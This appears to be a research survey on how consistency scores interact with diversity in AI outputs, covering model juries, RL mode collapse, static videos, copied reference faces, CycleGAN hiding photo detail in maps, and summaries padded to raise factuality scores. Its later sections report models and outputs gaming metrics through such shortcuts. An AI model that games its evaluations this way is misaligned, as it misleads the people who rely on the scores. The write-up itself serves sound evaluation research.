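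A vote among several models can still be much more accurate than a vote among repeated samples from one. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a vote among four different models was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for 32 samples from one of them. Different models also beat repeated samples when Liu matched their individual accuracy, so the gain was not simply due to stronger models joining the vote.

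Unanimous agreement among models is a more reliable sign of correctness in some subjects than in others. When Liu's four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Two models rarely make the same mistake by chance in mathematics, where a wrong answer can be almost any number, but they do so more often on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers. On GPQA, the models also had systematic errors in common, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

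Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors differ. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Tieman and Markou measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. Pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer errors, whereas differences in the meaning of their texts had almost no effect by themselves.

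A panel of models whose errors are more independent can still be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for the leading models GPT, Claude and Grok alone. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the comparisons, while the three-model panel's was right on 93.3%.

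## What is lost when a question has many good answers

Disagreement among samples is a sign of error only when a question has one correct answer. Suppose someone asks a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug, and it says ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and something wrong twice. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* to show how consistency scores can mislead. The model is right 90% of the time, but acetaminophen gets a consistency score of only 0.3, the share of samples that name it.

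Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 48.0% of the questions with one correct answer and 61.7% of those with six, but its average consistency score fell by 15.4 points, from 51.3% to 35.9%. The score of the 8-billion-parameter version fell by only 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the valid answers and alternates among them. Training it to give the same answer each time would make it less likely to give the other valid ones.

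### Variety in reasoning and variety in answers

Self-consistency voting benefits from variety in reasoning. A model that loses some of its routes to an answer may solve fewer hard problems, but the user receives the same result on questions it still gets right. When a question has several valid answers, however, the user never sees the ones the model stops producing.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *HypoSpace* that several scientific hypotheses often fit the same observations equally well. Suppose changing gene A affects genes B and C, changing B affects only C, and changing C affects neither A nor B. A might affect C only through B, or it might also affect C directly. A model that always gives the first explanation never contradicts the data, but a researcher who sees only that explanation has no reason to hold B fixed and check whether A still affects C.

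In design work, a candidate that looks good on a computer may fail in the laboratory. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that giving all valid answers equally often is the best protection against losing some of them. If any s of m valid answers become unusable, such a model still gives a usable one 1 − s/m of the time. If one of ten designs fails, for example, the model still gives a usable design 90% of the time, whereas a model that only ever gives one design might be left with nothing. Variety also matters in creative work, where ten suggestions for a story's opening line are of little use if they are all the same line, however good it is.

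### Frequency as evidence and as rarity

*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies test-time reinforcement learning on questions with several valid answers and describes a "frequency conflict". Training on votes uses frequency to judge correctness, so it favours common answers, but preserving variety would mean favouring rare ones. If one of eight rollouts differs from the rest, its answer may be a valid alternative or a mistake. It gets one vote in either case, so counting votes cannot distinguish the two.

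Three of the four tasks come from HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. In the first, the model must produce causal graphs, as in the gene example but with four variables. In the second, it is given the top view of a 3 × 3 grid and must produce an arrangement of blocks, up to three high, that would look the same from above. In the third, it must produce a logical expression that fits given inputs and outputs. In the fourth task, which comes from MACE, it must produce a number with some property, such as being prime, within an interval.

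Zhang and colleagues trained models on some problems and tested them on others. Their main measure was the recovery rate, the share of a problem's valid answers that appear in a fixed number of samples. The last column of the table shows results for models trained with gold labels and an extra reward for rare valid answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy, votes | Recovery, votes | Recovery, MS-TTRL | Recovery, gold labels |
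|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, causal graphs | 99.92% | 36.94% | 61.65% | 65.23% |
| Qwen3-8B, blocks | 99.87% | 9.07% | 57.13% | 54.51% |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.50% | 26.03% | 47.95% | 46.46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, causal graphs | 99.97% | 36.94% | 45.89% | 51.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, blocks | 99.87% | 9.07% | 28.39% | 27.75% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 81.79% | 31.03% | 46.00% | 46.15% |
| Phi-4-mini, causal graphs | 99.92% | 35.90% | 42.03% | 45.28% |
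| Phi-4-mini, blocks | 10.34% | 0.64% | 26.94% | 26.98% |
| Phi-4-mini, logic | 38.00% | 9.66% | 26.10% | 30.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MACE numbers | 65.99% | 34.39% | 44.26% | 68.19% |

After training on votes, Qwen3-8B was almost always right on the block task, but it had apparently learned only one correct answer to each problem. It found an average of 9.07% of the valid arrangements per problem, and 5.28% of all the valid arrangements in the test set. A top view with one, two or three occupied squares has 3, 9 or 27 valid arrangements, because each stack can have three heights. Finding one arrangement for each of the 29 test problems would give exactly both percentages if 3 problems had one occupied square, 9 had two and 17 had three.

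Accuracy was near perfect for all three models on causal graphs and for both Qwen models on blocks. In the other cases, the models trained on votes also gave many wrong answers. Phi-4-mini's accuracy of 10.34% on blocks is the same as always solving three of the 29 problems and never solving the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested TTRL-CoCoV, a variant of majority-vote training that encourages different lines of reasoning. With Qwen3-8B on blocks, it recovered 9.48% of the valid answers, hardly more than ordinary voting, so the more varied reasoning did not produce a wider range of answers.

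### Checking answers before favouring rare ones

MS-TTRL uses frequency only to measure how rare an answer is. To judge correctness, the model checks each of its distinct answers by assuming it is right, working out what would follow and comparing that with the facts in the problem. It runs this check eight times on each answer. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. If an answer passes five or six, the model checks it again the next time the problem comes up.

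An answer that counts as correct earns

0.9 + 0.1 × G/n,

where G is the number of rollouts and n is the number that gave this answer. An uncertain answer earns the share of checks it passed, and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose six of eight rollouts give a valid arrangement A, one gives another valid arrangement B, and one gives an impossible arrangement C. If the checks judge all three correctly, the rewards are:

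| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from MS-TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, valid | 6 | 1 | 1.03 |
| B, valid | 1 | 0 | 1.70 |
| C, impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The vote gives B and C the same reward, so training makes both less likely. With MS-TTRL, the average reward in the group is 0.99, and training increases the likelihood of B the most.

Across the ten combinations of model and task, MS-TTRL recovered an average of 19.13 percentage points more of the valid answers than the better of the two voting methods. For Qwen3-8B on the blocks task, it recovered 57.13% of them. Perfect recovery is unrealistic there because independent samples repeat each other by chance. If the test set has the mix of problems inferred above, even a model that gave every valid arrangement equally often would recover only about 78% in the 27 samples allowed.

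On that task, MS-TTRL did slightly better than training with gold labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its partial rewards for uncertain answers encouraged exploration. But the gold-label method favoured rare answers much more strongly than MS-TTRL did, and they found that stronger scaling reduced MS-TTRL's recovery on blocks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that self-checking is better than having the labels.

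The extra checks increased training time by about 23% compared with ordinary majority-vote training but barely changed peak memory. Storing earlier verdicts avoided about three quarters of the checks. Accuracy fell somewhat, for example from 99.97% to 93.75% for Qwen3-1.7B on causal graphs. When Zhang and colleagues applied full-strength rarity scaling to every answer with a positive reward, including uncertain ones, accuracy on that task fell to 59.59%, although recovery rose from 45.89% to 49.46%.

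MS-TTRL was less successful on the MACE number problems. It recovered more valid answers than voting but fewer than the untrained model, and its accuracy was 67.00%, compared with 82.83% for training with gold labels. A likely reason is that a 1.7-billion-parameter model often misjudges whether a number is prime, whereas the rules for stacking blocks are easier to check. Many open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, have no comparable check.

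### How much of the loss comes from voting

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on blocks make it possible to separate the effect of voting from that of ignoring rarity. These are the recovery rates:

| What decides which answers earn a reward | Without rarity scaling | With rarity scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.07% | 9.07% |
| The model's own checks | 10.35% | 28.39% |

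Rarity scaling has no effect when a majority vote sets the reward, because only one answer per problem is rewarded. Training normalises the rewards within each group, so multiplying that single reward by a constant leaves the update unchanged. Rewarding the two most common answers lowered accuracy to 22.10% and recovery to 2.81%. The second most common answer could be wrong, and rarity scaling then made the model more likely to give it.

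Replacing the vote with checks alone added only 1.3 points, while making both changes added 19.3. Either problem alone can cause almost the whole loss, so no fixed share of it is due to agreement. This result comes from one small model on one task, but experiments with gold labels also show that variety can disappear without voting.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemma-3 4B on the same three kinds of puzzle, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. Compared with ordinary training, their correction for rarity raised the share of valid answers the model recovered from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for blocks and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logic. Some narrowness may also come from the original model, since Chen and colleagues found that language models can keep giving valid answers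 but cover a smaller share of them as the number of possibilities grows.

### Why a correct reward can settle on one answer

Suppose a model gives a valid answer A 50% of the time, another valid answer B 10% and a wrong answer C 40%. A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0. The expected reward is the combined probability of A and B, so it doesn't depend on how the model splits that probability between them. As Lochab and colleagues show, a model that always gives A is as good under this reward as one that gives A half the time and B the other half.

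Gradient steps still favour A. The average reward here is 0.6, so by the rule for single gradient steps, the logit changes are +0.20 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.24 for C, multiplied by the learning rate. Sinha and colleagues write the resulting change in the ratio between two answers as

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B,

where a is an answer's reward minus the average. When A and B earn the same reward, this becomes (p_A − p_B) × a. The more common answer therefore gains on the other for as long as some wrong answers keep the average below 1.

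If this continues until C falls to 1%, A has 96.1% and B has 2.9%. A was five times as likely as B at the start and is now 33 times as likely, even though both earned the same reward. B's logit rises throughout, but A's rises much faster. By this point, only about one in five groups of eight rollouts includes B, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong. In their equation, the ratio stays the same if every answer earns the same reward, and it changes more and more slowly as wrong answers disappear. They also claim the result holds whatever penalty or exploration bonus training uses, but the equation describes reward maximisation without those terms.

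With a KL penalty measured from the original model, the exponential formula from earlier multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, so the optimum keeps the original ratio of five to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this preserves the original model's preferences and that weakening the penalty doesn't help rare answers catch up. If A and B earn slightly different rewards, a weak penalty can also eliminate the one with the lower reward. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by about 22,000.

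Lochab and colleagues simulated ordinary training on a problem with three correct answers that all started with the same probability. Chance differences between samples put one answer ahead, and training then concentrated probability on it. With an entropy bonus, the training objective is highest when equally good answers are equally likely, but in their experiments with real models the bonus brought only small and inconsistent gains in pass@k.

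### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

Sinha and colleagues correct the imbalance with inverse-probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by its current probability. A common answer appears in more rollouts but earns less each time, so the two effects cancel out. The average change in an answer's logit becomes

r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

where r_i is its original reward, p_i is its probability and the sum covers the rewards of all possible answers. In the example the sum is 2, so the changes are 0 for A, +0.8 for B and −0.8 for C. They reach zero when A and B each have 50%.

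The program estimates each probability from the answer's share of the rollouts, with a minimum to prevent enormous rewards. MS-TTRL uses a milder version of this scaling. The estimates are noisy, and results can vary unpredictably with the number of rollouts. With a minimum of 0.2 on the causal task, Sinha and colleagues recovered 43.9% of the valid answers with groups of 16 rollouts, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

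Inverse-probability scaling was also tested on drug design, where a program scored molecules on several properties, including how well they should bind to a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 and whether chemists could make them. With 10,000 evaluations, an established method called REINVENT found 418 different molecules that scored above 0.85. Inverse-probability scaling raised this to 1,580.

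The method can keep too many mediocre answers when rewards are graded, because it makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. If two excellent answers each have a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones each have a reward of 0.1, the mediocre ones together get 83% of the probability. The method works best when invalid answers have a reward of zero and the valid ones are about equally good.

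### Variety in generated images

For image generators, consistency often means that a picture matches its prompt. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) measured this by turning each prompt into questions and having another model answer them from the picture. It measured variety by comparing ten images made from the same prompt. A prompt for a dog with a Frisbee in its mouth doesn't specify the dog's colour or surroundings, so ten pictures of the same dog in the same field can all get the highest consistency score.

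Many image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture. The generator calculates one output with the prompt and one without it, then combines them as

λ × (output with prompt) + (1 − λ) × (output without prompt).

Values of λ above 1 exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Raising λ generally made images more consistent with their prompts but less varied. Since nothing else about the model changed, this is good evidence of a trade-off. Generating several images and keeping the ones that best matched the prompt had a similar but weaker effect.

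Astolfi and colleagues also found that newer models were more consistent and realistic than older ones but less varied. This comparison is harder to interpret because the models differed in other ways too. All of them are now several years old, but Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *DIMCIM*, a test that uses everyday objects to compare what image models produce by default with what they can produce on request. For example, one older model made refrigerators in few colours by default but could make them in many when the prompt named a colour.

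As models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, they became better at producing requested features, but their default output became less varied. In one model whose training data Teotia and colleagues could examine, variety in the training images had a correlation of 0.85 with variety in the output. Training data may therefore strongly affect variety, whatever score developers use to tune the model.

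In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), people compared how much models varied particular features of an object and judged Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 the most varied. Automatic measures matched the human judgements only 80% of the time even when the models were clearly different, so small differences in automatic scores are weak evidence that one model produces more variety than another.

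Training on human preferences can also make images more alike. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video models, explains that the models used to predict people's preferences tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colours, and training then shifts the images towards these. One remedy is to group similar images and add λ/|C| to each image's reward, where |C| is the size of its group and λ sets the strength of the bonus. An image unlike any of the others gets the full bonus even if it is unusual because something went wrong, so the quality score still has to penalise bad images.

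### Uniformity in open-ended text

Researchers disagree about how uniform language models are in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that the models' responses are strikingly alike and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, it reported that different models' responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

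Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example using several methods, including labelling what each response compared time to, and found that the responses did not form two clusters. They also criticised the original paper for using responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor about time resembles a recipe. They conclude that much of the reported uniformity arises because the responses answer the same prompt, although some of the effect remains.

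They also reject the claim that only training changes can solve the problem, because changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. They do not settle whether the "hivemind" is real, but their results suggest that a model's default responses can be less varied than what it can produce, as with the refrigerators.

Consistency rewards are only one possible cause of the remaining uniformity. Sinha and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human preferences made responses more repetitive or narrowed their style, even though many responses would have been acceptable. Such training usually rewards what people or a reward model prefer, without comparing a model's samples with each other. Similar training data could also make different models write alike. This evidence does not show how much each cause contributes.

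## How images, videos and summaries score well by doing less

A model can also score well for consistency by leaving out part of the task. A video generator can keep a subject steady by hardly moving it, and a summariser can avoid contradicting an article by copying sentences from it. Some developers have trained models on a score or task that allows such a shortcut. In other cases, researchers have shown only that the score favours the shortcut, which doesn't prove that a model trained on that score would learn to take it.

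### Videos that barely move

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, a benchmark for models that predict what a robot's camera will see, give a typical formula for comparing a clip's frames. If f₁ stands for the image features of the first frame, f₂ for those of the second and so on, frame t scores

(cos(fₜ, f₁) + cos(fₜ, fₜ₋₁)) / 2,

the average of its similarity to the first frame and to the one before it. The clip's score is the average over its frames, so a frozen picture gets the maximum of 1.

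Huang and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between consistency and motion when they tested four text-to-video models for VBench. Their prompts for subject consistency all asked for a moving subject, such as an animal or a vehicle. They measured motion with a program that estimates how far each part of the picture shifts between frames.

| Model | Subject consistency | Motion score |
|---|---|---|
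| CogVideo | 92.2% | 42.2% |
| LaVie | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| ModelScope | 89.9% | 66.4% |
| VideoCrafter | 86.2% | 89.7% |

Ranking the four models by motion gives the exact reverse of ranking them by consistency. Huang and colleagues suggest that some of LaVie's high scores probably came from generating fairly static scenes. But fast movement is harder to generate without distortion, so the same pattern could appear even if no model had raised its consistency score by reducing motion. Four models, all now several years old, are too few to separate these explanations.

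VBench scores motion separately, as does Huang and colleagues' later VBench++, so anyone reading the full results can see that a clip is still. Averaging the scores makes this much harder to see. VBench has five scores for how a clip changes over time, and a frozen clip would get close to 100% on four of them and 0% on motion. Its average would be about 80%, compared with 85% for CogVideo.

Shang and colleagues instead build motion into the consistency score:

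final score = C × min(1, M/γ),

where C is the raw consistency, M is a motion score between 0 and 1, and γ is a threshold. A clip with enough motion keeps its full consistency score, while one below the threshold loses part of it. The motion score is

M = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(v/τ − 1))),

where v is the average speed of the fastest 5% of pixels, τ is a reference speed and α sets how sharply M rises around that speed. If the shorter side of the picture is 256 pixels, τ is 6 pixels per frame. Because the formula uses only the fastest pixels, a small moving robot arm can count as motion even if everything else in the scene is still.

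Shang and colleagues don't publish values for α or γ. With α = 5 and γ = 0.5, three invented clips would score as follows:

| Clip | Speed, pixels per frame | Raw consistency | Motion score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 3 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Moving | 6 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The still clip falls from first place to last. How far its score falls depends on α, because M is never exactly zero. With α = 1, it would keep a score of 0.54. The slow clip also loses most of its score, even if the model was told to close a gripper gently and did so perfectly.

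The same penalty may fail for photometric consistency, a related score. To calculate it, a program shifts the pixels to match the next frame, shifts them back and measures the error. Shang and colleagues then divide 1 by the error and multiply the result by the motion factor. An almost perfectly still clip has an error close to zero, so 1 divided by the error can be very large. With the settings in the table, the motion factor for a still clip is 0.013. By the published formula, any result above 6.8 counts as the maximum, so a still clip with an error below about 0.002 would still get full marks.

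The trade-off also persists in the subject consistency results. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, had the highest motion score of the 14 models, at 0.74, but came 12th for subject consistency. Human judges rated it and Google's Veo 3.1 the best overall. The multiplication lowers the scores of still clips but gives no extra credit for handling difficult movement well.

Shang and colleagues also tested whether models respond to different instructions by giving each model the same first frame with three instructions and measuring how much the three videos differed (0 means no difference). CogVideoX had the lowest score, 0.008, which looks like constant-answer collapse in video form. Yet a judge model gave it the fourth-highest score for following instructions. The difference measure compares general features of the whole scene, so it may not detect small changes in what the arm does.

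Combining many metrics brought the scores closer to human ratings but did not make them good predictors of a model's usefulness. The average of all 16 WorldArena metrics had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, but only 0.36 with how well a robot performed when it used the model to plan its actions.

Both benchmarks show that frame similarity favours stillness, but neither study trained a video model on its scores, so they don't show whether such training makes a model's videos stiller. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with the motion factor in the reward and one without, and compare how much the subjects move in their videos.

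### Faces copied from the reference photo

A generator can also keep a subject consistent by copying an image the user supplied. *AnyID* (2026), a paper on generating videos of particular people, found that a system called SkyReels-A2 had the best subject-consistency score in its comparison, and attributes the score to this "copy-paste" effect.

The effect is easier to measure in still images. A user supplies a reference photo and a prompt, such as "the same person laughing in the rain". ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns the generated face and the reference face into vectors, and the usual score is their cosine similarity. Pasting the reference face into the picture gives the maximum score of 1, even if the person isn't laughing.

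*WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiID-Bench, a test that adds a second real photo. Each of its 435 cases has a real photo of one to four people (the target photo), a prompt describing it and a separate reference photo of each person. The main score is the similarity between a person's generated face and their face in the target photo.

A second score measures copying. It uses the angles between the face vectors, which are larger when the faces are less alike:

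copy-paste = (angle to target − angle to reference) / angle between target and reference.

The copy-paste score is 1 if the generated face matches the reference exactly and −1 if it matches the target. On pictures of one person, faces from the InstantID system had an average similarity of 0.464 to the target and 0.734 to the reference, which correspond to angles of 62.4 and 42.8 degrees. The two real photos are typically 58.6 degrees apart, so the score is (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6, or about 0.33. Xu and colleagues report 0.337, the average of the scores for individual pictures.

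Their comparison covered 15 systems. Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, later added another. These are some of the results for pictures of one person:

| Face | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference photo, pasted | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| AnyPhoto (2026) | 0.600 | 0.448 | 0.176 |
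| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| WithAnyone (2025) | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.408 | 0.324 | 0.099 |
| Target photo | 0.521 | 1.000 | −0.999 |

Two real photos of the same person have an average similarity of only 0.521, because pose, expression, make-up and lighting all vary. Eleven of the 15 systems produced faces closer to the reference than that. A score above 0.521 is not obviously an improvement, since a real photo of the right person would usually score lower.

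Changing the comparison photo does not remove the shortcut by itself. Xu and colleagues say that similarity to the target penalises excessive copying, but pasting the reference scores 0.521 on this measure, higher than the best system's 0.464. The copy-paste score detects pasting, but a generated face that is equally unlike the reference and the target scores 0, so a system can do well on this score by drawing a stranger. Xu and colleagues therefore rank systems by copy-paste score only if their similarity to the target is above 0.40 for pictures of one person, or 0.35 for groups.

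Copying also seems to make a generator follow the prompt less closely. Of all 15 systems, InstantID produced images that were the most similar to both photos but matched the text least. It also followed prompts worst of the systems tested on a separate benchmark. The systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that copying was the cause.

There is better evidence that the usual training task teaches models to copy. Developers often have only one photo of each person, so they crop the face from it and train the model to rebuild the photo from the crop. The easiest solution is to put the face back unchanged. The task therefore rewards the same shortcut as the similarity score, even though the score isn't used in this training.

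Yuan tested this by changing the training of AnyPhoto, a system that places several people at chosen positions in a picture. In one version, the reference faces came from the picture that the model had to rebuild. In another, training increasingly replaced them with faces from other photos of the same people, up to half the time, and blurred or recoloured the faces it supplied. The final version added a face-similarity loss, a penalty that shrinks as the generated face gets closer to the real person's face in ArcFace's vectors. These are the results for pictures of three or four people:

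| Training | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.836 | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| With swapped and degraded faces | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.071 |
| With the face-similarity loss as well | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

Swapping and degrading the faces removed most of the copying, but the model also stopped producing recognisable people. Adding the loss restored much of the resemblance but only part of the copying. The consistency measure was useful as a training target here because copying the supplied face no longer reliably produced the right picture. The reconstruction-only version still had the highest similarity to the target, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the model that copied most.

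The effect of the AnyPhoto component that feeds the face-recognition vector into every layer of the network also depended on the training task. When the model was trained only on reconstruction, adding the component raised the copy-paste score from 0.483 to 0.518. In the final version, removing it raised the score from 0.186 to 0.276 and lowered similarity to the target. When Yuan asked for line art, the versions trained only on reconstruction put what looked like a photograph of a face into the drawing, while the final version drew the face in the requested style.

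Xu and colleagues also used different photos of the same person to train WithAnyone. They first trained it on reconstruction for about 60,000 steps, then replaced half the training examples with pairs of different photos. The loss also pushed each generated face away from those of thousands of other people. This approach requires a lot of data. Their collection has 500,000 group photos of identified celebrities, with an average of 400 reference photos for each of about 3,000 people. Even with this training, WithAnyone's faces had a similarity to the reference of 0.578, compared with 0.521 for a second real photo of the same person.

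Some developers have gone further and used reinforcement learning. Yuan lists UMO among the systems that have explored this for pictures of several people. On pictures of one person, UMO had the highest copy-paste score of the 15 systems. A reward for matching faces may have encouraged this copying, but the results do not compare UMO with the same model before that training.

The benchmark also depends on the people being unfamiliar to the model. On pictures of three or four people, GPT-4o had the highest similarity to the target, 0.445, with almost no copying. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o having already learned what the people look like from television series. It could draw on more than the reference photo, while the other systems presumably could not do so to the same extent.

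A similarity score can also be too coarse to show whether an image depicts the right subject. In *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK*, Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025) give the example of a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. Two generated images lacked the spot but still scored highly on common similarity measures, apparently because both showed a beagle.

Kilrain and colleagues instead use the generated image to search a gallery of real photos of lookalikes. The image scores well if photos of the right individual come first in the results. To compare image networks on this task, they searched with real photos of cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards. CLIP gave photos of the same animal an average similarity of 0.925, but its search score was only 0.485 out of 1. A network specialised in recognising individual animals gave a lower average similarity (0.647) but a much better search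 score (0.803).

This method makes it harder for an image of a generic beagle to count as a match for a particular one. It would not detect pasting, because a pasted photo of the right dog works as well for the search as any other real photo of that dog. A thorough test of identity needs both the lookalikes and a measure of copying.

### Maps with photographs hidden in them

In the third case, a system trained directly on a consistency score learned to hide information. Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced the system, CycleGAN, in 2017. It converts images from one type to another, such as aerial photographs to street maps, and does not need matching pairs of images for training. Newer methods have since overtaken it, but the experiments on it are unusually clear.

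CycleGAN trains two networks together. F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes F and G to produce realistic results. But realism alone would allow F to draw a convincing map of somewhere else. To tie the map to the photograph, training also minimises the cycle-consistency loss,

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

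The first term measures how much a photograph changes when F turns it into a map and G turns it back. The second does the same for a map. If the map shows the right streets and buildings, G should be able to produce a photograph similar to the original.

G can't recover every detail from the visible map alone, however, because many photographs correspond to the same map. If ten spots on a roof can each be light or dark, the roof has 1,024 possible appearances, but the map shows the same grey rectangle for all of them. To achieve a low loss, G needs information about which appearance was in the original photograph.

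Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The system then turned a photograph it had not seen in training into a map, and reconstructed the photograph from that map. The reconstruction was almost identical to the original, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey in the map. When they increased the contrast within small areas of the map, they found a fine texture in regions that had seemed plain.

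They then added random noise to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖,

where z is the noise. Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, caused nearly the maximum change. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. By contrast, noise that varied more smoothly across the image had little effect. The visible map consists mostly of such smooth areas, so G was getting most of its information about the photograph from the faint, fine-grained signal.

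Another experiment showed that the hidden signal carried particular details. Chu and colleagues added a tree to a field in one copy of a photograph and a tree in a different place in a second copy, then recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both map changes to the original map, G drew both trees with no unexpected artefacts. The changes extended well beyond the trees, but G could still draw a tree when the researchers removed the distant part. Adding a change to the map of a different place sometimes produced artefacts instead of a tree, so the signal was not a simple code that worked in every map.

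Chu and colleagues also found that they could make G produce almost any aerial photograph they chose by adjusting the pixels of an arbitrary map step by step. The altered map looked the same as the original. As training progressed, smaller alterations were enough, which suggests that G had become more sensitive to faint signals while F learned to produce them. A map-to-photograph network trained separately from F would have had no such pressure to become sensitive.

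This is the clearest example described here of a shortcut produced by training on a consistency score. The loss required a good reconstruction but did not require the information to be visible in the map, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that the map is faithful. The hidden signal need not spoil the map for a human reader, but it makes G easy to manipulate. Chu and colleagues suggest that preventing it might lead the networks to learn more meaningful correspondences.

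One repair they propose, but did not test, is to give the map an additional channel for details that a map does not normally show. F could store the pattern on the roof there instead of hiding it in the picture. Reconstruction would then be possible without a faint signal, but the loss would still not show whether the visible part of the map was right, because G could get most of what it needed from the additional channel. Adding noise or compression between the two networks during training might block this particular signal, but the networks could learn one that survives this.

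### Summaries that copy or pad

Copying from the source is a safe way to raise a summary's factual-consistency score, but it skips much of the work of summarising, such as choosing the main points and stating them briefly.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six such scores. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. SummaC-Conv uses a model that judges whether one text implies another. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are language models trained specially for evaluation, and the sixth score is GPT-4o-mini's direct rating of the summary.

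They first trained a small classifier to predict human judgements from surface features such as word overlap. All six scores did best on summaries that this classifier confidently got right and much worse on those it confidently got wrong, with especially sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. A score that depends partly on word overlap will tend to be higher for copied text than for an equally accurate paraphrase.

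The next test, by Ramprasad and Wallace, used summaries with known errors and minimally corrected versions of them. They compared how each correction affected the score with the effect of adding random sentences from the source to the uncorrected summary. With every method except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, the added sentences raised scores disproportionately, often by as much as the correction or more, even though the original error remained.

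A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose a score rates each sentence 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, then averages the ratings. A summary with one true sentence and one false one gets 0.5. Adding two sentences copied from the source raises the score to 0.75, although the summary still contains the false claim. The scores in the experiment are more complicated, but they can share this weakness if they measure how much of the text is supported without considering which claims matter.

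UniEval and MiniCheck scores were also often lower when a sentence expressed the same idea with a negative, such as saying that someone "did not realize" a date was wrong instead of "mistakenly believed" it was right. A developer who selected summaries by these scores would therefore end up with more copying, because source sentences raise the score and some accurate rewordings lower it.

Even text with no information about the document could raise the scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for pairs of words that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for each method, which led them to the phrase "the document discusses". With four of the six methods (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck), this phrase alone scored more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding a phrase like this to the end of a summary raised these methods' scores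 by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error.

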